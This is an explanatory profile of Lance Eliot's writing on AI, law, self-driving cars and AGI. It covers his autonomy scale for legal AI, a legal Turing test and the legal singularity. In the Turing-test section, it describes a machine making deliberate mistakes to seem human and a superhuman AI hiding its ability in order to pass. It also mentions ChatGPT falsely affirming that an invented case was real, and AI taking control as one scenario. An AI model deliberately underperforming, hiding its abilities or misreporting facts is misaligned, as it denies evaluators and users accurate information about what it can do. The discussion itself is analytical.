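# Lance Eliot's writing on AI ethics, law, mental health and AGI

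## Who Lance Eliot is and what he publishes

Lance B. Eliot is an AI consultant, author and former professor who writes a long-running column on AI for the Forbes website. His main subjects are self-driving cars, the use of AI in law, the prospect of AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and chatbots that people consult about their mental health. He writes mostly for business readers and lawyers, and much less for AI researchers.

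Some terms recur throughout his work. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or other content on request, such as ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human intellectual ability in every area. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human intellectual ability.

The Forbes column pages were unavailable for research, so this account of Eliot's views relies on his papers, law-journal pieces, podcasts and newsletter, on column titles and summaries he posted elsewhere, and on what other people have written. It omits any positions he took only in Forbes.

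### Career

Nearly all the available information about Eliot's career comes from biographies that he appears to have supplied himself. The fullest is on the site of the National Law Review, an American legal publication, and its volume number suggests a date of about November 2024. According to that biography, Eliot was once a professor at the University of Southern California (USC), where he ran "a pioneering AI lab". He had also been a top technology executive, a venture capitalist and a partner in a major consulting firm. The biography gives no dates and does not name the laboratory or any of the firms. No independent record of the USC laboratory has come to light, so the claim currently rests on Eliot's word alone. The lack of a record is only weak evidence against the claim, because university laboratories often close without leaving much trace online.

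A note beside Eliot's article on machine learning and legal practice in the British *New Law Journal* also describes him as a former USC professor. The note opens with almost the same sentence as the "About the Author" paragraph in his paper *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020). Eliot most likely wrote both, so the note does not independently confirm the professorship.

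Eliot advises law firms about AI through his company, Techbrium Inc. The 2020 paper gives his title there as "Chief AI Scientist", and a March 2023 entry in the legal technology directory LawNext lists him as founder and chief executive. His profile on Thinkers360, a site where consultants and speakers advertise themselves, lists the company's founding date and number of employees as undisclosed.

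Eliot's Stanford connection is to CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, which the law school and the computer science department run jointly. He described himself as a Stanford Fellow there in 2020 and again in March 2023. His later National Law Review biography uses the past tense ("recently served as an invited Stanford Fellow"), which suggests that the fellowship had ended by late 2024. These statements are also his own, but he made them under his name in legal publications in two countries over several years, where a false one would have been easy to expose. The fellowship is therefore safer to accept than the unnamed laboratory.

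### The column and everything around it

Eliot claimed more than 6.8 million views for his Forbes column in the LawNext entry of 10 March 2023 and more than 8.1 million in the National Law Review biography of about November 2024. If both figures are right and count the same thing, the column gained some 1.3 million views in twenty months, or roughly 65,000 a month across everything he had ever posted there. The Forbes website had about ninety million visitors a month in 2023, according to *Big Business* (2023), Feven Merid's long report on the company in the Columbia Journalism Review. Eliot's readership is decent for one specialist writer but a very small part of the site's traffic.

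None of his biographies gives a total number of columns, but his Thinkers360 profile suggests his pace. Eliot imported 25 Forbes columns into it, dated from 24 March to 15 June 2022, an average of one every three and a half days. At that rate he would publish about a hundred a year.

All 25 titles mention self-driving cars, and all but one contain the phrase "AI Ethics" (the exception has "Ethical AI"). Their subjects range widely, including AI for children, the United Nations agreement on AI ethics, government orders to destroy an AI system as a penalty for wrongdoing, and the problem of keeping a dangerous AI confined. Each piece uses self-driving cars as the worked example, whether or not the topic seems to need one. In the short summaries, Eliot calls it a "nonsense belief" that AI is infallible, expects AI accidents of all kinds, and objects to companies that profess ethical principles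 and then ignore them. He is also interested in using one AI system to watch over another, though he warns that this can be tricky.

Before he wrote so much for Forbes, he wrote for AI Trends, a trade publication. His later papers cite his columns there, including "Singularity and AI" (July 2018) and "AI Arguing Machines" (November 2018). So he was writing about machine intelligence beyond the human level years before ChatGPT made it a common subject.

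He wrote most steadily in the legal press for the Daily Journal, a California newspaper for lawyers. His author page there lists 71 columns. Seventy appeared between July 2020 and November 2021, almost exactly one a week, and the other appeared in December 2022. He wrote about computable contracts, AI judges, the deskilling of lawyers, Wittgenstein's paradox about following rules, and a moment in the Kyle Rittenhouse murder trial when an argument over an algorithm confused the court.

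Eliot posted a burst of longer papers while he was writing his Daily Journal columns. By September 2020, when he posted *AI and Legal Argumentation* (2020), he had at least six papers out that applied his scale of autonomy for legal AI to different legal questions, such as the unauthorised practice of law or the principles of justice. The columns kept closely to the same topics. One on legal argumentation ran on 25 September 2020, the same month as the paper on that subject. In his reference lists, Eliot credits the papers to "Cornell University arXiv". arXiv is a public preprint server with historic ties to Cornell, where moderators screen submissions but nobody referees them. The credit might lead readers who don't know arXiv to think that Cornell had published or reviewed the papers.

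He also has two podcasts. Apple's directory lists 100 episodes of *Self-Driving Cars* and shows it as active from 2018 to 2026. The other podcast is about AI and law, with episodes from August 2023 to March 2024. In one episode, Eliot argues that lawyers will use AI to find legal loopholes and that lawmakers will respond by passing more laws. In another, he wants developers to include dissenting court opinions as well as majority opinions in the material used to build legal AI. He also has a newsletter, *AI For Mental Health*, with a dozen posts between February and June 2025.

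Eliot's books go back at least to *AI Guardian Angels for Deep AI Trustworthiness* (2016) and include *AI and Legal Reasoning Essentials* (2020). At least some of them reuse his journalism. According to a ThriftBooks blurb, one of the self-driving car books came out of his "AI Insider" series and podcasts. According to a DiscountMags blurb, a book on generative AI and therapy came out of the Forbes column and podcasts. The two blurbs share most of their wording, including the phrases "vital book" and "fascinating book".

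The size of Eliot's output is hard to judge because the same idea can appear as a column, a podcast episode, a preprint and a book chapter. Counting titles would overestimate how much separate work he has produced.

### What a Forbes contributor is

Eliot is a Forbes contributor, a freelance writer who publishes on the Forbes website under the Forbes name but does not belong to its newsroom. The New Law Journal note uses the word "contributor", while Thinkers360 uses "Forbes columnist", which fairly describes what he does but could suggest that he is on staff.

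Forbes introduced its contributor system in 2010. According to Jeff Sonderman's account for the journalism institute Poynter (2012), editors reviewed applicants' experience and credentials, then assigned each writer a subject and expected them to keep to it. Contributors published their posts without traditional editing, though a producer would look more closely at posts that drew many readers or reached the home page. Forbes paid some contributors by audience size, with ten times as much for a reader who returned within the month as for a new one.

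The arrangement has changed since then, mostly towards more supervision. In early 2018 Forbes announced that it would pay all of its 1,500 regular contributors at least $250 a month, with more for those who met traffic targets, and would drop the weakest tenth each year. CJR's *Will efforts at reinvention improve contributor networks?* (2018), which reported this, also has the most concrete evidence of earlier editing. Josh Steimle, a marketing entrepreneur who had written 164 articles for Forbes in three years, remembered hearing from his editor about six times.

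By 2023 Forbes had a desk that reviewed contributors' work, but Forbes journalists told Merid that they thought it inadequate. The volume of work may explain their view. Merid reported that Forbes had at least two thousand contributors, hundreds of them publishing on any given day, and a newsroom of around two hundred. The journalists were not neutral, because their union was in a contract dispute with management and its demands included clearer limits on contributors. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard, had no stake in that dispute and was harsher. He called the contributors "barely vetted, unedited, expected to produce at quantity", in a passage that Chris Roush (2022) quoted on the trade site Talking Biz News.

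Forbes' own description is more reassuring. Its job advertisement *Associate Editor, Contributors*, online in December 2025, is for an editor who will recruit and train members of a 2,200-person network and assign and edit their articles. The job mainly covers "evergreen" material, meaning explainers and advice that stay useful for a long time. The advertisement does not establish whether anyone edits a twice-weekly opinion column before it appears.

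It is not publicly known how closely anyone at Forbes reads Eliot's columns. The safest conclusion is that his place on the site reflects Forbes's judgement of his credentials and audience, and gives little assurance that a second person has checked any particular claim. This is no reason to dismiss his columns, but a factual claim in one of them is only about as reliable as the source he gives for it.

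Readers may not see the distinction. Randall Lane, then Forbes's chief content officer, argued in 2018 that they could, since the site labels contributors clearly. But although Forbes told Steimle never to call himself a Forbes writer, conference hosts introduced him as one, and his corrections meant nothing to them.

Sonderman also pointed out that many contributors earn their living from the attention they get, through book sales, speaking fees or their own businesses, and he wondered how this affects what they write. (Forbes required contributors to disclose conflicts of interest to the company in writing.) Eliot is one such contributor. He sells advice about AI to law firms, and he tells lawyers in print that they need to understand AI. His last Daily Journal column was titled "Lawyers wary of AI are missing the big picture".

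Eliot also criticizes exaggerated claims about AI. In his first column for the same paper, he complained about inflated talk of "robo-lawyers", and in a February 2022 article for the Global Legal Post he gave the career advice but also warned that people often exaggerate what AI can do. A consultant has an interest in lawyers taking AI seriously, but can still tell them that a given product is overhyped.

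Eliot's style seems to be his own rather than a product of the Forbes contributor system. Forbes has long rewarded traffic, which could explain his headlines about shocking revelations and greatly alarmed experts. But he also wrote about "odiferous law smells" and "techno-babble" in the Daily Journal, a subscription paper for lawyers.

### How others have received his work

Eliot has drawn little visible response for someone who publishes so much, and no scholarly assessment of his work as a whole seems to exist. His papers freely cite his own books and columns, but those citations are not evidence of influence on anyone else. The best evidence of outside regard is that editors of legal publications, above all the Daily Journal, kept printing him. This shows that he was useful to practising lawyers, but not that specialists in AI or jurisprudence accepted his arguments.

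Researchers have shown one possible sign of interest in Eliot's work. Stanford Medicine's *AI to Support Effective Treatment Implementation*, a page from a centre that develops AI tools for treating post-traumatic stress disorder, links to a 2025 Forbes article about Stanford's AI initiatives. The page does not name the article's author, but Eliot plausibly wrote it, because his newsletter carried a post in June 2025 about a Stanford initiative on AI and mental health research. Even if he did, the link would be little evidence of what the researchers think of his analysis, because the project is publicising favourable coverage of its own university.

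Published criticism of Eliot by name also appears to be scarce. The complaints from Benton and the Forbes newsroom are about the contributor system, so it would be unfair to count them as findings about him. The scarcity of criticism isn't evidence in his favour either, because most of what he has published has not been through a review in which someone would normally look for mistakes. Academics seldom write rebuttals of newspaper columns, and preprints don't get referee reports unless they are submitted to a journal.

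## Levels of autonomy for cars and for legal AI

Eliot's most systematic work is a scale for rating how far AI can do legal reasoning without a human. He adapted it in 2020 from the car industry's scale for self-driving cars, a subject he had covered for years.

### The car industry's scale

SAE International, an engineering standards body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers, defines six levels of driving automation in its J3016 standard. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, even if the car has safety aids such as automatic emergency braking. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 it does both, but the human has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the human must be ready to take over when it signals. At Level 4 the car still drives itself only in certain conditions, but no human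 needs to be ready to take over. At Level 5 the car does all the driving in all conditions.

The standard's term for these conditions is the operational design domain. It can specify places, types of road, weather or times of day. In a short article for the Robotics Law Journal, Eliot explained Level 5 as the ability to drive in essentially any circumstance that a human driver could manage. A Level 5 car therefore doesn't have to handle floods or blizzards that a human driver couldn't. Even so, no Level 5 car existed in July 2026, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund.

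Eliot's example of Level 2 in that article was a Tesla running its Autopilot software. His example of a company pursuing Level 4 was Waymo, the robotaxi business of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The levels do not rank driving skill, since a Level 2 car might handle far more roads than a Level 4 car, even though its driver must watch the road at all times.

### Level 5 and the unusual situation

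Eliot has returned to Level 5 several times on his *Self-Driving Cars* podcast, whose episode notes are one sentence each. He covered Levels 4 and 5 in August 2023 and the relative risks of self-driving cars that October. In January 2024 he discussed how edge cases, unusual situations that the designers may not have planned for, are "befuddling" progress. Another episode was about the idea of "ditching" Level 5, but it isn't clear from the note whether he favours it.

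The notes show that Eliot thinks unusual situations are holding self-driving cars back, and this is the caution that can be tested against the evidence. They contain no forecast for Level 5 and no estimate of crash risk.

Safety specialists also worry about edge cases. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that these unusual situations decide whether driverless cars are safe. He asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, standing among reflections of red lights, should count as one. Each edge case is rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet will keep meeting new ones, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Koopman places some hope in remote staff who can help when a car can't interpret a situation, provided that companies take seriously how well this works.

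### The trolley problem

The most famous unusual situation in this field is the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. For self-driving cars, the question is whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid hitting someone. Eliot does not take a side on this in his 2020 framework or in his episode notes from 2023 and 2024.

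Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, written for the Brookings Institution, argued that the trolley problem distracts people from more important design choices. She starts with how a self-driving car is likely to choose its actions. The car can never detect the full state of the road, because its sensors have limited range and other vehicles block the view. It instead uses a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the road might be in. A policy is a rule that links each belief to an action, such as braking or changing lane. Engineers choose a reward function R, and the software searches for the policy with the highest expected total of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where each R is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. This set-up is called a partially observed Markov decision process.

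Little of the trolley problem applies to self-driving cars. The bystander makes one choice and knows the outcome, while the car makes a long series of choices based only on probabilities. Engineers could train a car on trolley cases, perhaps thousands of times, but they would first have to specify which outcome was right, and philosophers disagree about that. For Roff, the moral decisions lie in the objectives and trade-offs that engineers build into the reward, such as how long to delay passengers to give a cyclist a little more room.

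The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff answers, defends the thought experiment as a way to isolate principles, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. He adds that programmers have time to think, unlike a startled driver, and so bear more responsibility for the result. Lin and Roff both seem to have a point.

Roff is right about where the choice happens. But an engineer who decides how much weight to give a passenger's injury relative to a pedestrian's has answered a version of Lin's question, even if nobody described it as a trolley problem. Roff's view has been the better guide to what goes wrong on real roads, since Waymo's trouble in 2026 came from roadworks and police cars.

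### Waymo's record in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million of those miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That is about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, a reduction of 96%. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

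Waymo did this analysis itself, but outside researchers got a similar result for an earlier period. IIHS studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles, and found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. For crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while Austin showed a 4% increase on a small sample. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies have no duty to publish.

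Waymo had more trouble on freeways, where it began offering trips in California in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Sataua (2026) wrote in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company had also paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed them from late July. Waymo said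 that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The suspension does not contradict the 82% figure, because Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways. For the same reason, the figure is not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways.

It is also weak evidence about Level 5. A Level 4 company can avoid conditions that its cars handle badly, and a regulator can make it do so. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. Waymo's service remained at Level 4 in a smaller domain, whereas a Level 5 car would have to handle the roadworks.

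Adding domains together does not get a car to Level 5 either. Mind Matters (2018), an outlet sceptical of large claims for AI, pointed out that a car with one program for highways and another for towns would also need to recognise which situation it was in, notice when that changed and switch programs. The Burlingame closure fits this description quite well, because an ordinary stretch of freeway had become a construction site. Roadworks are common, so failing to handle them is more worrying for Level 5 than failing to handle a child in a yellow raincoat would be.

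Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's service is "highly automated" rather than autonomous, because remote staff still step in when cars have problems.

Eliot's caution about unusual situations still looks right, but Level 5 is the wrong test of whether self-driving cars have succeeded. Waymo started its public driverless service in one city in 2020 and now runs in 15 metropolitan areas, with more than half a million rides a week. If it keeps expanding the places and conditions in which its cars can drive, the trips that only a Level 5 car could make may matter to very few passengers.

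### Seven levels for legal AI

Eliot wrote that he proposed his scale for legal AI because sellers of legal software could make almost any claim about their AI, and buyers had no common measure to check those claims against. The table lists his levels, with examples and his view of the state of the field in 2020.

| Level | Name | Eliot's examples | Status in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Manual work on paper | In use |
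| 1 | Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online documents | Widely in use |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Searches in ordinary language, machine learning to predict cases | Some in use |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning for legal reasoning | Mostly prototypes and research |
| 4 | Domain autonomous | Legal reasoning in one area of law without a human | None |
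| 5 | Fully autonomous | The same across all areas of law | None |
| 6 | Superhuman | Legal reasoning beyond human ability | Indeterminate |

Level 0 can include some old office equipment, and Eliot spends a paragraph on whether a fax machine belongs there or at Level 1. He expected sellers to argue more over the line between Levels 1 and 2, since they would all want the higher rating. Level 3 is for software that goes beyond ordinary automation but cannot yet work alone. He was somewhat reluctant to include it because critics consider "semi-autonomous" a vague category that is easy to misuse.

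At Level 4, the software makes a large step from what Eliot calls a "legal assist" to a "legal advisor". It works within a domain, which could be a field such as bankruptcy or immigration law, or a task such as legal research. Level 5 covers every domain, and Eliot called it aspirational, with no clear path to it.

Eliot adopted the SAE standard's numbering from zero, its progression from low to high autonomy, its rule against fractional levels (no product can be a Level 2.5) and, most importantly, its operational design domain. He argued that without domains, a scale would have to treat autonomy as all or nothing.

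Eliot added Level 6 himself. The SAE scale stops at what a human driver can do, but he thought it prudent to allow for AI that surpasses human intelligence. He called the level a placeholder that might stay empty permanently, and he did not predict that AI would reach even Level 5.

Eliot's Level 6 measures ability, although the levels below it are supposed to measure independence. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate the two and treat autonomy as a choice that designers make, whatever the system is capable of. Waymo's cars, for example, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate, yet they remain at Level 4. Legal software could likewise beat every human at one narrow task and still be useless outside it. Eliot's scale has no level for such software, because his Level 6 includes everything in Level 5.

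The lower levels have a less obvious weakness. SAE defines its levels by who steers, who watches and who takes over, whereas Eliot describes his Levels 1 to 3 mainly through examples of technology. Yet early in the same paper he says he will avoid tying autonomy to particular techniques, because techniques change, and he quotes the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis in support. By 2026 the techniques had changed, as he expected, and his examples were dated.

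### Where a brief-writing assistant belongs

Suppose in 2026 a lawyer gives an AI research assistant the facts of a landlord-tenant dispute. The assistant searches for relevant cases, picks the strongest and drafts a brief, a written argument for the court. The lawyer checks, corrects and signs the draft.

The assistant does more than word processing, so Levels 0 and 1 do not fit. Level 2 is possible, since the lawyer asks for help in ordinary language and remains in charge. But the assistant also builds a legal argument, and Eliot gives machine learning for legal reasoning as an example of Level 3. Level 3 therefore fits his examples best, though they do not rule out a higher rating.

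A seller could argue that the assistant is at Level 4 because it did the research and writing by itself, within one area of law, and perhaps the lawyer checks the result only because professional rules require it. Eliot's paper gives this argument some support. He says that a law office's choice to do a task by hand when software could do it does not put the task at Level 0. By the same reasoning, a lawyer's choice to check a brief would not seem to lower the level of the software that wrote it. The seller could also make the domain as narrow as necessary. Eliot saw this problem himself and imagined a subdomain of a subdomain, several times over, so narrow that autonomy within it would be almost trivial.

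He offers a "reasonableness test" to settle such disputes, meaning that people should respect the general spirit of the levels until somebody devises something more exact. The test would not decide between a reasonable buyer who says Level 2 and a reasonable seller who says Level 3. Feng and colleagues propose a five-step scale based on the user's role, on which the lawyer would probably count as an "approver", the fourth step. That classification is easier to make, but it describes how people use the assistant and doesn't establish whether they could safely stop checking its work.

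The SAE approach suggests that it is better to classify a legal AI assistant by who has to notice its mistakes. If the assistant cannot reliably flag its own errors, the lawyer must check everything, much as the driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road. By that measure, the assistant belongs at Level 2 even if it writes well.

Invented case citations show why the writing is a poor guide. In 2023 the plaintiff's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in a New York federal court, filed a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The false cases had plausible names and, on the surface, some features of real decisions. A careful reader could still have caught them. The judge found flaws of style and reasoning in one and called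 its legal analysis "gibberish". The lawyers had used ChatGPT as if it could work alone, when it needed constant supervision.

IIHS warns that many people trust Level 2 cars too much and that the monotony of supervising them wears down attention. Similarly, a lawyer who has checked forty sound citations from an AI tool may well skim the next one.

Better software can prevent this error by looking up every citation in a database. That would not show that the software is autonomous, because a brief can cite a real case for something the court never decided, and catching that error requires reading the case. To show that lawyers could stop checking, a seller would need a record of how often unchecked work goes wrong, comparable to Waymo's crash rate per mile.

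### Whether a driving scale suits law

Such a record would be much harder to compile for law, because people often disagree about what counts as a legal error, whereas everyone can agree that a crash happened. In most lawsuits competent lawyers argue for opposite results, and the losing side has not necessarily reasoned badly. Judges on the same court also dissent from one another. Eliot defines autonomous legal reasoning as legal reasoning done without human help and on a par with that of a person versed in it. Two AI systems could both meet that standard and give a client opposite advice.

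Eliot knows that law is not mechanical, and quotes the Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas, who denied that law is a set of calculating machines "where answers come tumbling out". But he does not say how a rater should allow for this. Rating tasks separately, as he permits, would partly help, since some legal tasks have answers that anyone can check, such as whether a case exists or when a filing deadline falls. For judgement about which argument is best, expert graders could compare AI briefs with human ones without knowing which were which. Their verdict would show whether lawyers find the work acceptable, but not whether it is correct.

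Legal domains are also harder to define than driving domains. A divorce can raise questions of tax, property and immigration, so an AI adviser limited to family law would have to recognize when a question fell outside its field, much as a self-driving car must recognize a construction zone. Eliot replies that nobody has fixed the boundaries of driving domains either, yet the industry still uses Level 4. The SAE standard does leave those boundaries open, but in California the DMV's permits set them, and Eliot's scale has no comparable permit.

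Some critics would abandon levels altogether. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the law, calls them a fallacy because they put a chatbot that answers questions on the same spectrum as a system that acts by itself. The objection partly applies to Eliot's scale, which rates only legal reasoning. An assistant that files a brief with the court poses a different risk from one that hands it to a lawyer, even if their legal reasoning is identical. *Beyond Automation* (2025) makes autonomy depend on accountability and predictable reasoning as well as capability, and lists legal analysis among the areas where human judgement should stay central. A lawyer who signs a bad brief can be fined, as the lawyers in *Mata* were, and software cannot take over that responsibility, however high its rating.

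By contrast, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. The SAE levels gained that role only because regulators and manufacturers adopted them. Eliot suggested that a standards body might one day certify legal software in a similar way. One obstacle he noticed is that a seller who claims Level 4 could face legal liability if the product falls short, so the sellers with the most inflated claims have a good reason to avoid being rated.

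## AGI, superintelligence and the law

Eliot's seven levels give buyers of legal AI a common vocabulary but no way to check a seller's claim. He proposed a test for that purpose in *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* (2020).

### A Turing test for lawyers

The mathematician Alan Turing devised his "imitation game" in 1950 so that people could ask whether machines think without first defining thinking. A questioner exchanges messages with two hidden participants, one human and one machine, and then tries to say which is which. If the questioner cannot tell, the machine passes.

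Eliot keeps this arrangement but limits the questions to law. He wants a legal expert as the human participant and, at most levels, a second one as the questioner, who must be able to judge the answers. The human may use a computer, since otherwise one long calculation would reveal which participant was the machine, but should have only limited access to AI. The machine may make deliberate mistakes to seem human, which Eliot calls "artificial stupidity".

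The test gets harder as the claimed level rises. It does not apply to Levels 0 to 2, where the software has no autonomy to test. At Level 3 it is a loose exercise that helps developers see what their system lacks, and a pass counts only as "notable". At Level 4 the rules are rigorous, but a pass counts only for the area of law tested. A seller who claimed Level 4 for the landlord-tenant assistant described earlier would have to test it against a housing lawyer, with another housing lawyer asking the questions. At Level 5 the questions have to cover every area of law, and since no single lawyer knows them all, the test needs several experts.

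Eliot recognises that a single round proves little, since the questioner could toss a coin. He suggests repeating the test but does not say how many times, and the number matters. If experts can spot a particular AI 80% of the time, they would still make at least one mistake in about two out of three five-round tests, and a seller could present that as evidence that the AI was hard to distinguish from a lawyer. Over a hundred rounds the experts would almost certainly do far better than chance, so sellers have a reason to prefer short tests.

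The test is better at exposing a weak product than at certifying a strong one. Like any blind comparison by experts, even a long test would not show that the AI's answers were correct, and it would be poor at detecting rare but serious errors, such as an invented case in one brief out of a thousand.

The test breaks down at Level 6, which covers superhuman legal AI. Eliot suggests using the world's best lawyers and questions that have defeated human reasoning, though he doubts that people could design a good test for something cleverer than themselves. A more basic problem is that an AI passes by seeming human. If it solved a problem no lawyer had solved, it would reveal that it was an AI and fail, so it would have to hide the ability the test was meant to find.

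Eliot feared that vendors of legal AI would make "shallow assertions", and technology executives have since made such assertions about AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

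Naming a test would not have settled the matter either, because a score can depend on how the test is run. The AGI Society reported two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which requires an AI to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Eliot was therefore right to make the rules of a test one of its main elements.

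### The legal singularity

The "technological singularity" began as a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Von Neumann thought accelerating technology was approaching a point beyond which human life could not go on as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed how this could happen. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

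In *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), Eliot distinguishes three meanings of "singularity": AI reaching human intelligence, AI surpassing it, and AI producing further intelligence by itself. He argues that human-level AI could transform society without becoming superintelligent, because people could copy it all over the world.

The legal singularity is a narrower idea, which Eliot takes from a 2016 paper by the Toronto law professor Benjamin Alarie. Alarie predicted that more data and better methods of inference would eventually "make legal uncertainty obsolete". People might still dispute the facts, but once they agreed on them, the legal result would be clear and anyone could look it up. A freelancer with only one client, for example, could find out at once whether tax law treated her as an employee. Alarie expected the change to be gradual and the resulting law to be too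 complex for anyone to understand completely.

The two singularities share a name and some inspiration, but the legal one needs neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion. Eliot maps the legal singularity onto his levels of autonomy. Experiments would occur at Level 3, single areas such as family law would become certain at Level 4, and all of law would follow at Level 5. Level 6 would add superhuman AI. He says he is describing how the legal singularity might arrive, not predicting that it will.

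Eliot also thought that people writing about the legal singularity were making unstated assumptions, so he listed twelve dimensions on which their accounts can differ.

| Dimension | Range of views |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the wider singularity | Can come before it, or only with or after it |
| Pace | Gradual or sudden |
| Capability | Roughly human-level AI or superintelligence |
| Cornerstone | Absolute legal certainty or some remaining doubt |
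| Scope | Some areas of law or all of it |
| Legal profession | AI helps lawyers or replaces them |
| Social outcome | Dystopian or utopian |
| Justice | Less fairness or more |
| Paradoxes | AI this capable would have no obvious flaws, or it still could |
| Defeaters | Obstacles come from inside the legal world or outside it |
| Explainability | Law becomes inscrutable or easier to understand |
| Control | Humans stay in charge or AI takes over |

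The list helps readers see where two writers disagree, but not which of them is right. Its dimensions also overlap. For example, if human-level AI is enough for the wider singularity, a writer who thinks the legal singularity requires superintelligence can hardly expect the legal one to come first.

In *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice* (2020), Eliot calls the choice between a wholly utopian and a wholly dystopian future false, because AI could strengthen one principle of justice and weaken another. For instance, AI might give more people access to the courts by providing cheap legal advice, but make the courts less open by producing decisions that nobody can explain.

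Weber, one of the critics Eliot discusses, warned that software trained on past decisions would make the legal system's existing inequalities permanent. Eliot answers that an AI with human intelligence might notice such biases and overcome them, but he admits that sceptics regard this as an "insert miracle here" argument. The sceptics have a point, because an AI that detected a bias would still need a standard of fairness to correct it, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

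His doubts about legal certainty are more persuasive. If certainty has to be absolute, the smallest remaining doubt would prevent the legal singularity. Certainty is also only one of the three aims that the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch gave law, alongside justice and purpose, and a perfectly predictable law can be unjust. Eliot also draws on John Braithwaite, who argued that precise rules work well for simple and stable matters, but that broad principles can give more certainty where the subject is complex, changing and worth a lot of money. Tax law is usually all three, yet it is Alarie's main example, and he expected it to rely increasingly on complex rules.

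The strongest objection comes from the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato, who argued that law becomes less certain over time as its rules gain exceptions and ambiguities. AI could speed this up if, as Eliot predicted on his podcast, the hunt for loopholes leads to more laws. Each new law would raise new questions, so AI might create uncertainty about as fast as it removed it.

Eliot's *The Next Era of American Law* (2020) describes an earlier hope for certainty among American lawyers. From the Civil War to the First World War, many of them treated law as a science whose truths they could discover. The legal historian Grant Gilmore called this period the Age of Faith and the one that followed it the Age of Anxiety.

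### Timelines and catastrophe

In 2020 Eliot would not say whether the technological singularity was coming. He contrasted the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who thought it was near, with the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who thought it might never be near, and he pointed out that many forecasts depended on breakthroughs nobody had yet made. No independent source confirms any date he has since given for AGI or superintelligence.

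That agnosticism has become harder to defend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, over five years, expert forecasts of AGI have moved from around mid-century towards the near term. The forecasts depend heavily on how AGI is defined. In one survey, the estimated date for the full automation of labour became almost fifty years earlier but was still 2116, partly because full automation required employers to adopt the technology as well as researchers to invent it.

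The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much narrower milestone. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update.

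The milestone matters because AI that can do a company's programming might help to build its own successors, which would be a first step towards Good's explosion. Eliot did not think that superintelligence depended on such an explosion. He wrote that it might arrive in a more "mundane" way, or that the explosion might be "more of a whimper than a bang". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats self-improvement as only one of four routes, alongside scaling AGI up, finding a new approach to AI, and combining many AI systems into large collectives.

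Eliot also complained that nobody could say what would count as superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues offer a rough definition: a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Eliot was right to separate superintelligence from an intelligence explosion, but whether one happens greatly affects the timing. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI soon speeds up AI research a great deal, but could otherwise take decades.

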